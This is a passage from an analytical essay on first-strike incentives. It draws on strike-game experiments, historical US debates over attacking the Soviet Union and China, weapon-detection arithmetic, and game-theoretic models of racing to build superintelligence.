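Other things being equal, a lower threshold should still produce more strikes, but across these studies it does not. About twice as many individuals struck at a threshold of 40 per cent as at 33. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi suggest that people are readier to strike when an attack would hurt them more. Consistent with this, strikes were more common in the games that put a larger share of the game money at risk. In the 2016 game, 80 per cent of the money was at risk and 42 per cent of lone players facing another individual struck. In the 2013 game, two thirds was at risk and 34 per cent struck over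 both experiments, and in the 2017 game, half was at risk and 19 per cent struck. But the procedures also differed, and none of these studies varied the damage within a single experiment.

Mifune and colleagues had expected both individuals and groups to strike more often when they faced a group. Instead, the strike rate was much the same in three of the four match-ups and jumped when a group faced a lone individual. These lone individuals had the most reason to strike, but they mostly waited and were the least aggressive players in the experiment.

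Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations. A group's members had 1,200 yen to lose between them, while their lone opponent had only 400. The group may also have assumed, wrongly, that a lone opponent would panic. Governments usually decide in groups whether to strike first, but five minutes of discussion made groups facing other groups no more cautious than individuals facing other individuals.

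Confidence may matter too. In the 2017 experiment, 30 per cent of men pressed and only 5 per cent of women, a gap that had not been statistically significant in 2013. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi suggest, as one possible explanation, that men were surer of being faster. In their game, the threshold falls from 33 per cent to 20 for a player who is certain of pressing first. They also cite an experimental wargame in which overconfident players attacked more. The same reasoning would apply to a government that overrated its ability to launch its missiles first.

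### Who the rival is

Before the game, the researchers sorted the Hokkaido students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The share who struck was 19.3 per cent whether the other player came from their own group or the other one, so an arbitrary label evidently does not make a stranger more frightening.

Nationality can affect whether players strike first. *War or Peace?* (2017) reports a version of the game played by 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Each student faced an opponent from each country and saw only that opponent's flag. Anyone who was struck lost everything. The Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. Students who saw the relationship between two countries as more competitive also struck more often.

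Those who had pressed the red button could then switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount. A player who only wanted protection did not need the red button's extra damage. Based on this and other measures, the researchers judged that the strikes were mainly defensive.

Students' existing attitudes could reflect many other differences between them, so the second experiment changed attitudes directly. The researchers showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews that presented economic ties between the United States and China favourably or unfavourably. The favourable interviews reduced strikes against Chinese opponents but not against Japanese ones. The unfavourable interviews increased strikes against Chinese opponents.

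The payoffs were the same whichever interview people had watched, which supports Bostrom's remark that the danger of a safe first strike depends on how the two countries regard each other. But the unfavourable interviews also made viewers angrier about China's rise, so fear may not have been the only cause of the extra strikes.

### Rivals who can catch up

In the button game, a player who waits may be attacked seconds later, so a strike made out of fear is preemptive. A longer game also allows preventive strikes. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all accumulated earnings, earned much less afterwards and could not retaliate. From four versions of the game, Abbink and de Haan concluded that players showed no pure nastiness but strongly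 feared it, and that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80 per cent of players struck, although striking brought no material gain.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race and recruited 228 students in Australia. In each of twelve rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. Players could strike in any of these rounds or in a thirteenth. A strike cost A$1.50 and worked safely only for the player with more rockets. If both players had the same number of rockets, a strike by either ruined both, much as it would if each had a secure second-strike capability. A strike by the player with fewer rockets ruined only that player.

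If both players care only about money and each knows that the other does, neither should ever strike or buy a rocket. A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so nobody needs rockets for that round. Nobody then has a reason to strike in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The students behaved quite differently. In the basic version, a player struck in 13 of the 29 pairs. Twelve pairs stayed level by buying a rocket every round, and none of them struck. In the other 17, one player got ahead. The player who was ahead struck in 13 of these pairs, and in nine of them did so as soon as they had the advantage. Peace cost each player in the level pairs A$12, in a session where average earnings were A$31.50.

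The researchers then hid each player's rockets from the other. Only 3 of 29 pairs ended in a strike, one of them by mistake. In 16 pairs, a player had an advantage without knowing it, and none of these players used it. Players who could not tell whether a strike would be safe nearly always held back. Bostrom removed the same kind of doubt from his altered Cold War by making submarines easy to track.

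When the researchers instead gave one player a head start of half a rocket, so that the two could never be level, one player struck in 21 of 30 pairs. Nine of the favoured players attacked in the first round, before their rivals had bought anything. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, whereas seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A narrow lead was more dangerous than a wide one, probably because the rival could reverse it with a single purchase.

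The arms race results complicate Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi's suggestion that unilateral disarmament might reduce attacks made out of fear. They base it on the first button game, in which hardly anyone struck a player whose button did not work, and they mention the dispute over the clause in Japan's constitution that restricts its military. But that player could never acquire a working button, while a weaker player in the arms race could rearm in the next round, and many were struck before they did.

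The motives are also harder to separate in this game. A player with more rockets is safe for the moment, so he can only fear losing the lead. But he may instead strike to stop paying for rockets, since a strike costs less than two of them. Three of the 13 strikes in the basic version came in the final round, when players had no later rounds to fear, and these look like spite. In a survey afterwards, 82 per cent of those who had bought rockets in the two versions without a head start gave insurance or security as their reason, and fewer than 5 per cent said they had wanted to strike.

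A fourth version kept the head start but added trade. The two players could also divide A$7 each round if they agreed on the shares, and a strike ended all later bargaining. With trade, the share of pairs in which a player struck fell from 70 to 27 per cent. In the threshold model, trade raised the cost of striking a peaceful rival.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on bargaining between a rising power and a declining one, which could accept the rising power's offer or fight. The declining power fought less often when the coming shift in power was smaller. It also fought less often when the rising power could commit itself in advance, which solved the commitment problem that Fearon described. Communication and repeated dealings reduced the number of wars too.

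### From students to governments

The small stakes matter less than they seem to, because the threshold depends on the relative size of the possible losses, not their absolute size. A bigger problem is that students know in advance that a strike will work and will cost 100 yen, whereas no government has had that kind of assurance about a nuclear attack. The games therefore resemble Bostrom's altered Cold War much more than the real one, and a 50 per cent strike rate among students is not an estimate of what governments would do. People also have stronger moral qualms about killing millions than about taking a stranger's money.

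In the button games in the table, about a fifth to a half of the people who played alone paid to disable someone who might harm them, even though there was no prize for doing so. This is good evidence that fear can lead normally motivated people to strike. The evidence on what restrains them is weaker, because the findings on hidden arsenals and on trade each come from a single comparison of fewer than 60 pairs.

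Abbink and colleagues think it possible that national leaders with expert advisers would come closer than students to the peace that the theory predicts from rational players, but warn that even a slight doubt about the other side's rationality can lead a rational player to arm or strike. Institutions do not necessarily calm people down either. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) ran a group version of the button game in which players felt intense fear and hope when threatened but did not change their behaviour. When Song made the groups more like real ones, by adding punishment in one experiment and leadership in another, the players tended to attack preemptively.

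## Nuclear first strikes that were considered, from 1945 to today

American officials proposed attacking a much weaker rival during the years of U.S. nuclear monopoly and early superiority after 1945, during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and as China approached its first nuclear test in 1964. No president ordered an attack. The arguments for and against attacking are some of the best evidence on what a government does when it expects acceptable losses from a first strike.

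### The years of American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the postwar years. He uses the term to mean striking an enemy that appeared to threaten the country with a strategic air attack, which includes some cases that Mueller and colleagues would call preemption. Leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it, because it went against an American ideal of never striking first. But in August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke publicly of waging war to get peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

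The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. By June 1950 it had nearly three hundred, and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic device ten months earlier, and could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling a bomb into a harbour on a merchant ship. The Soviet position was bound to improve, so anyone who thought war was inevitable could argue for fighting it soon.

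In May 1949, a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that hitting seventy Soviet cities with atomic bombs would not be enough to win the war. Planners wrote that assumption into an emergency war plan. An American first strike would therefore have started a long war, with the Soviet army still able to advance into western Europe. Bostrom's imagined first strike avoids this problem because it completely destroys the victim.

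The policy debate peaked in early 1950. From February to April, the State Department official Paul Nitze led the team that drafted NSC-68, a strategy paper for the National Security Council. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than the previous autumn. In the threshold model, a greater fear of attack is a reason to attack first, but Nitze's team rejected preventive war and called for a rapid military build-up. They argued that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

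Officers who disagreed had little chance of starting a war on their own. Truman kept most nuclear weapons separate from the military, and Eisenhower began transferring operational ones to direct military control only in June 1953. The United States had also tried to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan of 1946.

These years fit only part of the definition of a Type-2a vulnerability. The definition's death threshold, 15 per cent of the world's population, was about 380 million people in 1950, roughly twice the population of the Soviet Union. A few hundred early atomic bombs could not have killed that many. The period still shows how a government treated an advantage it expected to lose.

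### A limited first strike over Berlin

By 1961 the weapons were far more destructive. In June the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the West accept a German peace treaty by December, with West Berlin becoming a neutral "free city". In August the East Germans built the Berlin Wall. The Pentagon had one plan for general war, SIOP-62, which called for hitting the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, North Korea and China with thousands of nuclear weapons, whether or not China was in the war.

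The plan would have killed an estimated 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland, according to *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the blog Unredacted. That is about 7 per cent of the people then alive. Soviet retaliation and any nuclear winter would have added to the total, so a war fought on this plan might well have passed Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold.

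Much of the plan's scale came from a wish to be certain. Unredacted cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that the planners wanted as much as a 97 per cent chance of destroying each of the first 200 targets. If one weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a target, reaching 97 per cent takes three weapons per target. Even then, about six of the 200 targets would survive on average.

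On 20 July 1961, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that studied how a nuclear war would go, briefed Kennedy on the likely death tolls. Afterwards he remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race," according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). Some of the subcommittee's studies examined wars in which the United States struck first. The subcommittee initially projected that the United States would prevail, but its final report described a "nuclear stalemate".

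Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought the plan was catastrophic and looked for a smaller one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) described him as a Harvard professor with "considerable status and influence" who was presumably at the White House only temporarily. The historian William Burr traces what happened to Kaysen's proposal in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001).

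Kaysen wanted contingency plans for a limited first strike on the handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles in case the crisis turned violent. Major William Smith, who condensed the paper in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), described a small, well-coordinated attack that relied on surprise. Kaysen accepted that it was risky, but he thought sparing Soviet cities would give the Soviets a reason to spare American ones and lessen their "irrational urge for revenge".

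He meant to reduce the number of deaths, and his plan would probably have killed fewer people than SIOP-62. It would also have reduced *a*, what an attacker loses by striking a rival who was going to wait. A president who would never order the killing of 200 million people might order an attack on a few missile sites, so a more humane plan could have made a first strike more likely.

The military balance made the idea plausible. The American Prospect (1994) reports that the United States had 185 intercontinental missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs at about this time. American intelligence believed the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for such missiles.

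On 19 September, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, sent General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a list of questions that Burr thinks reflected the president's concerns. Taylor asked whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and how great the danger of a false alarm was.

Kennedy met his commanders the next day. General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command, did not believe the low estimate of Soviet missiles and feared a surprise attack. He advised that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. But if Power was right that the Soviets had missiles nobody had found, Kaysen's limited strike would have missed them.

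The surviving record is brief and includes no response from Kennedy to this advice. He did ask how quickly the Soviets could launch. Lemnitzer reported a week later that an alert crew needed 5 to 10 minutes with a fuelled missile and 15 to 30 minutes with an unfuelled one. A crew on routine standby with an unfuelled missile needed up to three hours. A surprise attack might therefore catch many missiles on the ground, but an attack during a crisis, as Kaysen planned, might catch few because Soviet crews would be on alert.

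Lemnitzer tacitly rejected the limited option in October. He objected that the United States lacked forces that could survive an attack. Vulnerable forces have to be used quickly or not at all, which leaves little room for flexible plans. He did not object to striking first, since the existing plan already had an option to preempt. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a later chapter of Nitze's biography, records that Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, opposed limited use of nuclear weapons to defend West Berlin. The government was still studying such uses on 19 October, when the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961) considered how the Soviets would interpret them.

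By then Khrushchev had dropped his deadline. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that Kennedy had approved. He hinted that American intelligence knew how few missiles the Soviets had, and said that any attack that provoked American retaliation would be an act of self-destruction. Gilpatric meant to deter the Soviets, but a government also has more reason to fear a first strike when it learns that its rival knows its arsenal is small.

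Burr concludes that Kennedy knew of the first-strike plan but was more interested in avoiding the use of nuclear weapons. Kaysen had proposed an option for use once a war had begun, so nobody in this episode asked Kennedy to break a stable peace.

### China's first bomb

China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, so it could not have retaliated with them. An attack on its nuclear plants would have been preventive, and would have fallen far short of Bostrom's threshold unless it led to a much larger war. The case is still informative because Kennedy badly wanted something done about a weak rival, and his officials wrote down in detail the problems with attacking.

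In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified papers to reconstruct the US debate over whether to attack China's nuclear facilities. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear China "intolerable". William Foster, who directed the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous plane could destroy the Chinese facilities.

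Bundy insisted in 1988 that this had been only talk, but Burr and Richelson found that officials had ordered contingency plans for air attacks and studied covert ones. Historians still disagree about what Kennedy himself intended.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on China's nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate, the war might spread, and the United States would find it hard to justify its actions. He thought China might give in quickly if the Soviets cooperated.

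The Soviets would not cooperate. Khrushchev had shown no interest when Kennedy raised the subject in 1961, and in May 1963 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, refused to discuss it with Bundy. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that a nuclear China would become more restrained, because those without such weapons "shouted the loudest".

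American planners continued without them. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to set back the programme with conventional bombing. The plan they finished in December required a great many sorties, which is probably why they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that the Chiefs' superiors ignored the suggestion.

Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, offered commandos. When they met in September, Kennedy asked him whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a place as remote as Baotou, a suspected nuclear site, without being shot down. Kennedy did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he thought had been based more on hope than on realistic planning.

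Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did the most to weaken the case for an attack. In a study finished in October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. Because the United States could destroy Chinese targets and China could not reach American ones, he thought China was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. His argument made waiting look less harmful, though a strike was as dangerous as before. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy that, if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

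In April 1964 Johnson examined ways to carry out the strike. Destroying the plants completely from the air would take too many American sorties, and the United States had no agents in China to attack them on the ground. Taiwan could not mount an air raid alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help. A team of 100 saboteurs might badly damage the plants without destroying them.

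Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack made in response to Chinese aggression, but even then the Chinese or the Soviets could mistake a raid deep inside China for the start of a full-scale war.

Bundy and another White House aide complained that a paper based on Johnson's work played down the political effects of a Chinese bomb. George Rathjens of the arms control agency later argued that the United States would suffer far more than China if each lost two or three of its biggest cities. He also thought Johnson had underrated how much an attack would discourage other countries, such as India, from building their own bombs.

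American analysts misjudged both the material in China's first bomb and the date of its test. The bomb used uranium from the plant at Lanzhou, which had produced satisfactory highly enriched uranium by January 1964. The analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, believed that Baotou had a reactor to make the plutonium, and thought that Lanzhou was behind schedule. China tested the bomb on 16 October, though in August the analysts had judged that it would not test until after the end of the year. A sabotage raid on Baotou alone, the site Johnson thought a Nationalist team might conceivably destroy, would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

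On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and he approved their advice that day. They did not rule out attacking China's nuclear plants if war broke out for other reasons, or a joint operation with the Soviets. Ten days later, Dobrynin told Bundy that a Chinese bomb had no importance against either superpower.

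The president also had reason to hold back because he was running for re-election on a peace platform and trying to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Proposals to attack continued after the test. In 1965 Nitze, now secretary of the navy, and other navy officials suggested sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, the Soviets threatened China's nuclear forces, though it is uncertain whether they meant it.

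Burr and Richelson believe that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China behaved cautiously once it had the bomb, much as Robert Johnson had predicted.

### Why no president attacked

Perhaps no strike was ever safe. In 1949 the planners doubted that bombing would defeat the Soviet Union, in 1961 Power did not trust the count of Soviet missiles, and in 1964 nobody could be sure they had found all the Chinese plants. If that is why presidents held back, the historical record is no reason to expect restraint in Bostrom's altered Cold War, where he assumes many of these obstacles are gone. On this view, a Type-2a vulnerability would open as soon as technology made a first strike safe enough.

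But neither the Soviet Union in the late 1940s nor China in 1964 could have done much damage to American cities, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain every decision not to strike. American leaders also worried about a long land war, the safety of allies, world opinion, and the chance that the attack would achieve little. A new weapon or sensor would not necessarily remove these concerns. They all belong in *a*, and suggest that Bostrom's definition needs a stricter standard of safety than surviving "relatively unscathed".

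Some scholars think leaders held back because of the nuclear taboo, a norm against using nuclear weapons whatever the military advantage. This differs from an older objection to starting wars at all, which appears in Gentile's ideal of never throwing the first blow and in much of the reasoning in NSC-68. In the Chinese case, nearly all the serious options were conventional, so a taboo on nuclear weapons could not have ruled them out. The taboo may explain why nobody took up the Joint Chiefs' suggestion of a nuclear attack.

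Neither norm stopped people from proposing attacks. Kaysen, a civilian adviser, proposed a nuclear first strike because he was looking for a way to kill fewer people. Most of the surviving objections are practical, but this may understate the effect of moral ones. An official who found an attack unthinkable might well have argued that it would need too many sorties, because his superiors expected that kind of argument.

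If a norm prevented these strikes, then a safe first strike would be less dangerous than Bostrom fears, as long as the norm lasted and each side believed that the other shared it. A government that trusted its own restraint but not its rival's would still fear an attack. Norms can also strengthen or weaken faster than governments can build or dismantle submarines and missile silos.

The remaining explanation is that leaders did not want the war, even on favourable terms. Lyndon Johnson was averse to confrontation with China and seems to have regarded its bomb as tolerable, whereas Kennedy had called it a menace. They faced much the same China less than a year apart, so on this view a Type-2a incentive depends partly on who is in power, and the same technology could be harmless under one government and disastrous under the next.

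This is hard to test against the explanation that an attack's likely consequences deterred leaders. Kennedy never saw Robert Johnson's studies, and Burr and Richelson say that nobody will ever know whether he would have acted. A leader who expects an attack to fail also has less reason to want one.

The written record gives most support to the explanation that the United States held back because of the downsides of striking, including possible failure and its political consequences. But the evidence has a serious gap, because the United States was so far ahead in all three cases that it had fairly little reason to fear a disarming strike, whereas Bostrom's danger depends on two rivals that both have reason to fear one. Power's advice to strike first if war was inevitable comes closest to that situation and matches Ellsberg's reasoning almost exactly, but Kennedy never had to decide whether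 to follow it.

### How much luck was involved

Bostrom cites an estimate by Lundgren (2013), based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. If the risk was the same every year from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, a 50 per cent chance of war is about 1.6 per cent a year. Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 alone was between one in three and one in two.

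The same near misses can support the sceptics Waltz and Mueller, who think the risk was always very low. A false alarm that an officer correctly dismisses might show that the world was one bad decision from war, or that one of several checks worked. Anyone estimating a probability from these incidents has to judge how likely each was to escalate, and there is no record of nuclear wars to check those judgements against.

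The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The superpowers had a 43 per cent chance of avoiding one for those 42 years if the risk was 2 per cent a year, and a 96 per cent chance if it was 0.1 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 31 per cent after learning that no war occurred.

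The dispute also covers accidents and unauthorized launches, which could have started a war even if neither government had any reason to attack. A high estimate of the risk of war would therefore not by itself show that leaders had been tempted to strike first. But an incentive to strike first makes false alarms more dangerous, because it leaves less time to check them, so a low estimate like that of Waltz and Mueller would be evidence of crisis stability.

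### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

If doubt about whether a strike would work has helped to prevent one, better ways of finding the enemy's weapons could be dangerous. The United States may already have had such an advantage at sea during the Cold War. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew which were in port and where the others were. He felt able to do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at short notice.

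If he was right, part of Bostrom's altered Cold War was real, at least on one side. But a first strike still wasn't safe, because the Soviets also had land-based missiles, and from 1985 they put some on road-mobile launchers, which were harder to hit than silos. "Something quite serious" may also mean far less than sinking every submarine, and the navy never had to prove that it could do even that much.

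A first strike must be nearly perfect. If a navy has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten missile submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. To be 95 per cent sure of sinking them all, the navy would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each. It would also have to attack them at nearly the same time, because the loss of the first would alert the rest.

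Bostrom cites Lieber and Press (2017) for the claim that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI, drones and delivery systems now threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. Small arsenals are at greater risk partly because an attacker has fewer targets to destroy. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying all of them is about 60 per cent for ten targets and 0.6 per cent for a hundred.

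When targeting missiles on trucks, striking quickly after finding them matters at least as much as having good pictures. Suppose a truck drives at 50 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives half an hour after a satellite last photographed it. The truck could by then be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any truck within 5 kilometres, covering that area takes at least 25 warheads, but one would be enough if the delay were cut to six minutes.

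Halving the delay between photographing a truck-mounted missile launcher and striking it divides the area the truck could have reached by four, so software that finds the launcher in an image within seconds could matter a great deal. But the warhead still has to fly to the target, and that flight time alone lets the truck escape unless the attacker can keep watching it and redirect the warhead on the way. Roads and terrain help the attacker by limiting where the truck can go, while cloud, tunnels and decoys help the defender.

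Recognition errors also add up. If a search area held 50 launchers and 100,000 ordinary lorries, a system that found every launcher but mistook one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would report 150 launchers, 100 of which would be lorries. The attacker could use three times as many warheads, or lose time checking each target again. If the system missed even one launcher, the attacker might not find out until that launcher fired its missile.

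Finding submarines is a different problem because water blocks most of the signals that satellites use. Software could help pick out a faint sound from the noise of the sea, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it. A navy could protect its submarines by making them quieter, keeping them in waters it controls, or destroying the sensors. These measures make tracking harder, but a government can't learn from them how well a rival is currently tracking its submarines.

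An attacker who is unsure of finding every weapon has a reason to wait, as the students did when they could not see each other's rockets, but a defender who is unsure whether all its weapons can be found has a reason to worry. If the Soviets did not know how closely the Americans were following their submarines, they may have been calmer than the facts justified. Today a government could make the opposite mistake and overestimate its rival's sensors.

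Some of the defender's remedies are themselves dangerous. A country with a few dozen missiles could build more, as long as its rivals did not take this as preparation for a first strike. It could also plan to launch on warning, or let junior officers fire if they lost contact with the capital. These two policies would make its forces harder to disarm, but would also make it easier to start a war by mistake. Lemnitzer, though speaking for the stronger side, described the same pressure in 1961 when he complained that forces unable to survive an attack had to be used quickly.

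## The race to superintelligence as a gamble with everyone's safety

Bostrom's Type-2a category covers accidents as well as deliberate destruction such as a first strike, if rivalry led somebody to risk the accident. His example, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", is an altered history of the first atomic bomb test. He suggests in a note that something similar could happen in a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

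### Castle Bravissimo

The name comes from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the physicists got this calculation wrong, rather than the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The report on ignition concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

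In Castle Bravissimo, the project's leaders would much rather everyone waited out the ten years of study, but they accept a 1 per cent risk of ignition because they cannot make Hitler wait. Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a even though their incentive is only to risk devastation, not to cause it.

Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival will get a monopoly on the bomb if it waits, and thinks such a monopoly half as bad as annihilation. The expected harm from waiting is then 10 per cent of annihilation, so the government will test at any ignition risk below 10 per cent. A neutral country might think the rival's monopoly only a tenth as bad as annihilation, and would accept no more than a 2 per cent risk. If the true risk were 5 per cent, the government would test and expose the neutral country to a risk it would not accept, which is the risk externality.

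The calculation leaves out the rival's own test, which could also ignite the atmosphere. Whether air can burn this way is a fact of physics, the same for both countries. Including the rival's test raises the limit from 10 per cent to about 11. If the chance that the rival will test is 50 per cent, the limit is 33 per cent. If the rival is certain to test, there is no limit, since the world will face the same risk whatever the government does.

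A 1 per cent risk is far from the "extremely likely" devastation that the VWH requires. It would take 69 independent gambles of that size to make disaster more likely than not. The bomb test was a single gamble, because a safe explosion would have settled the question. AI developers train a new generation of models every few months and might take a new risk each time.

Bostrom's note on AI describes a leading developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or give up its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. This danger depends on how careful the developer is, unlike the danger of atmospheric ignition.

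### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

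A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds safely, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and that enmity is 0.8. If the leader took full precautions, the runner-up could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.2. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.25, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it. To win, the runner-up would then have to choose a safety level just under 0.05, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.05 to it (0.25 × 0.2).

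The leader wins with a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. In general, a leader ahead by *D* chooses a safety level of *D* / *e* if *D* is smaller than *e*, and full safety otherwise. Both teams would be four times better off if the leader could take full precautions and trust the runner-up to hold back. The disaster would thus result from a failure to coordinate, which places it under Type-2a.

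The 75 per cent is so high partly because full precautions in this example would set the leader back by five times its lead. The figure also applies only to a lead of that size. Each team's capability in the model is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.8 have a 59 per cent chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads.

The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster that the model's formulas imply for several cases, depending on what the teams know about capabilities.

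| μ and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners on safety, whereas a team that knows nothing has to allow for the chance that it is far ahead and would be taking unnecessary risks. When enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, but under other conditions the reverse can be true.

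Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also recommend building trust between teams and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners saves little time.

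"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described real AI researchers as close to the state of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That description no longer fits, because developers now publish their models' test scores and each has a fair idea of how many months separate it from the others. The paper's model implies that this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, since the race is safest when developers are completely ignorant.

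### Whether fear of catastrophe restrains a racer

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that fear of losing control could give a state a self-interested reason to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*.

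For two evenly matched states, at the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that both race if *C* is below 1.6 and that each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above 8.9. Between these values, each does best to copy its rival, so the game is a stag hunt like the one between the nuclear powers. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state then gains less by racing.

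If one state is ahead by 0.2, it prefers to pause even if its rival races once *C* is above about 1.4, but the state behind keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion" because the leader's caution gives the state behind an opportunity.

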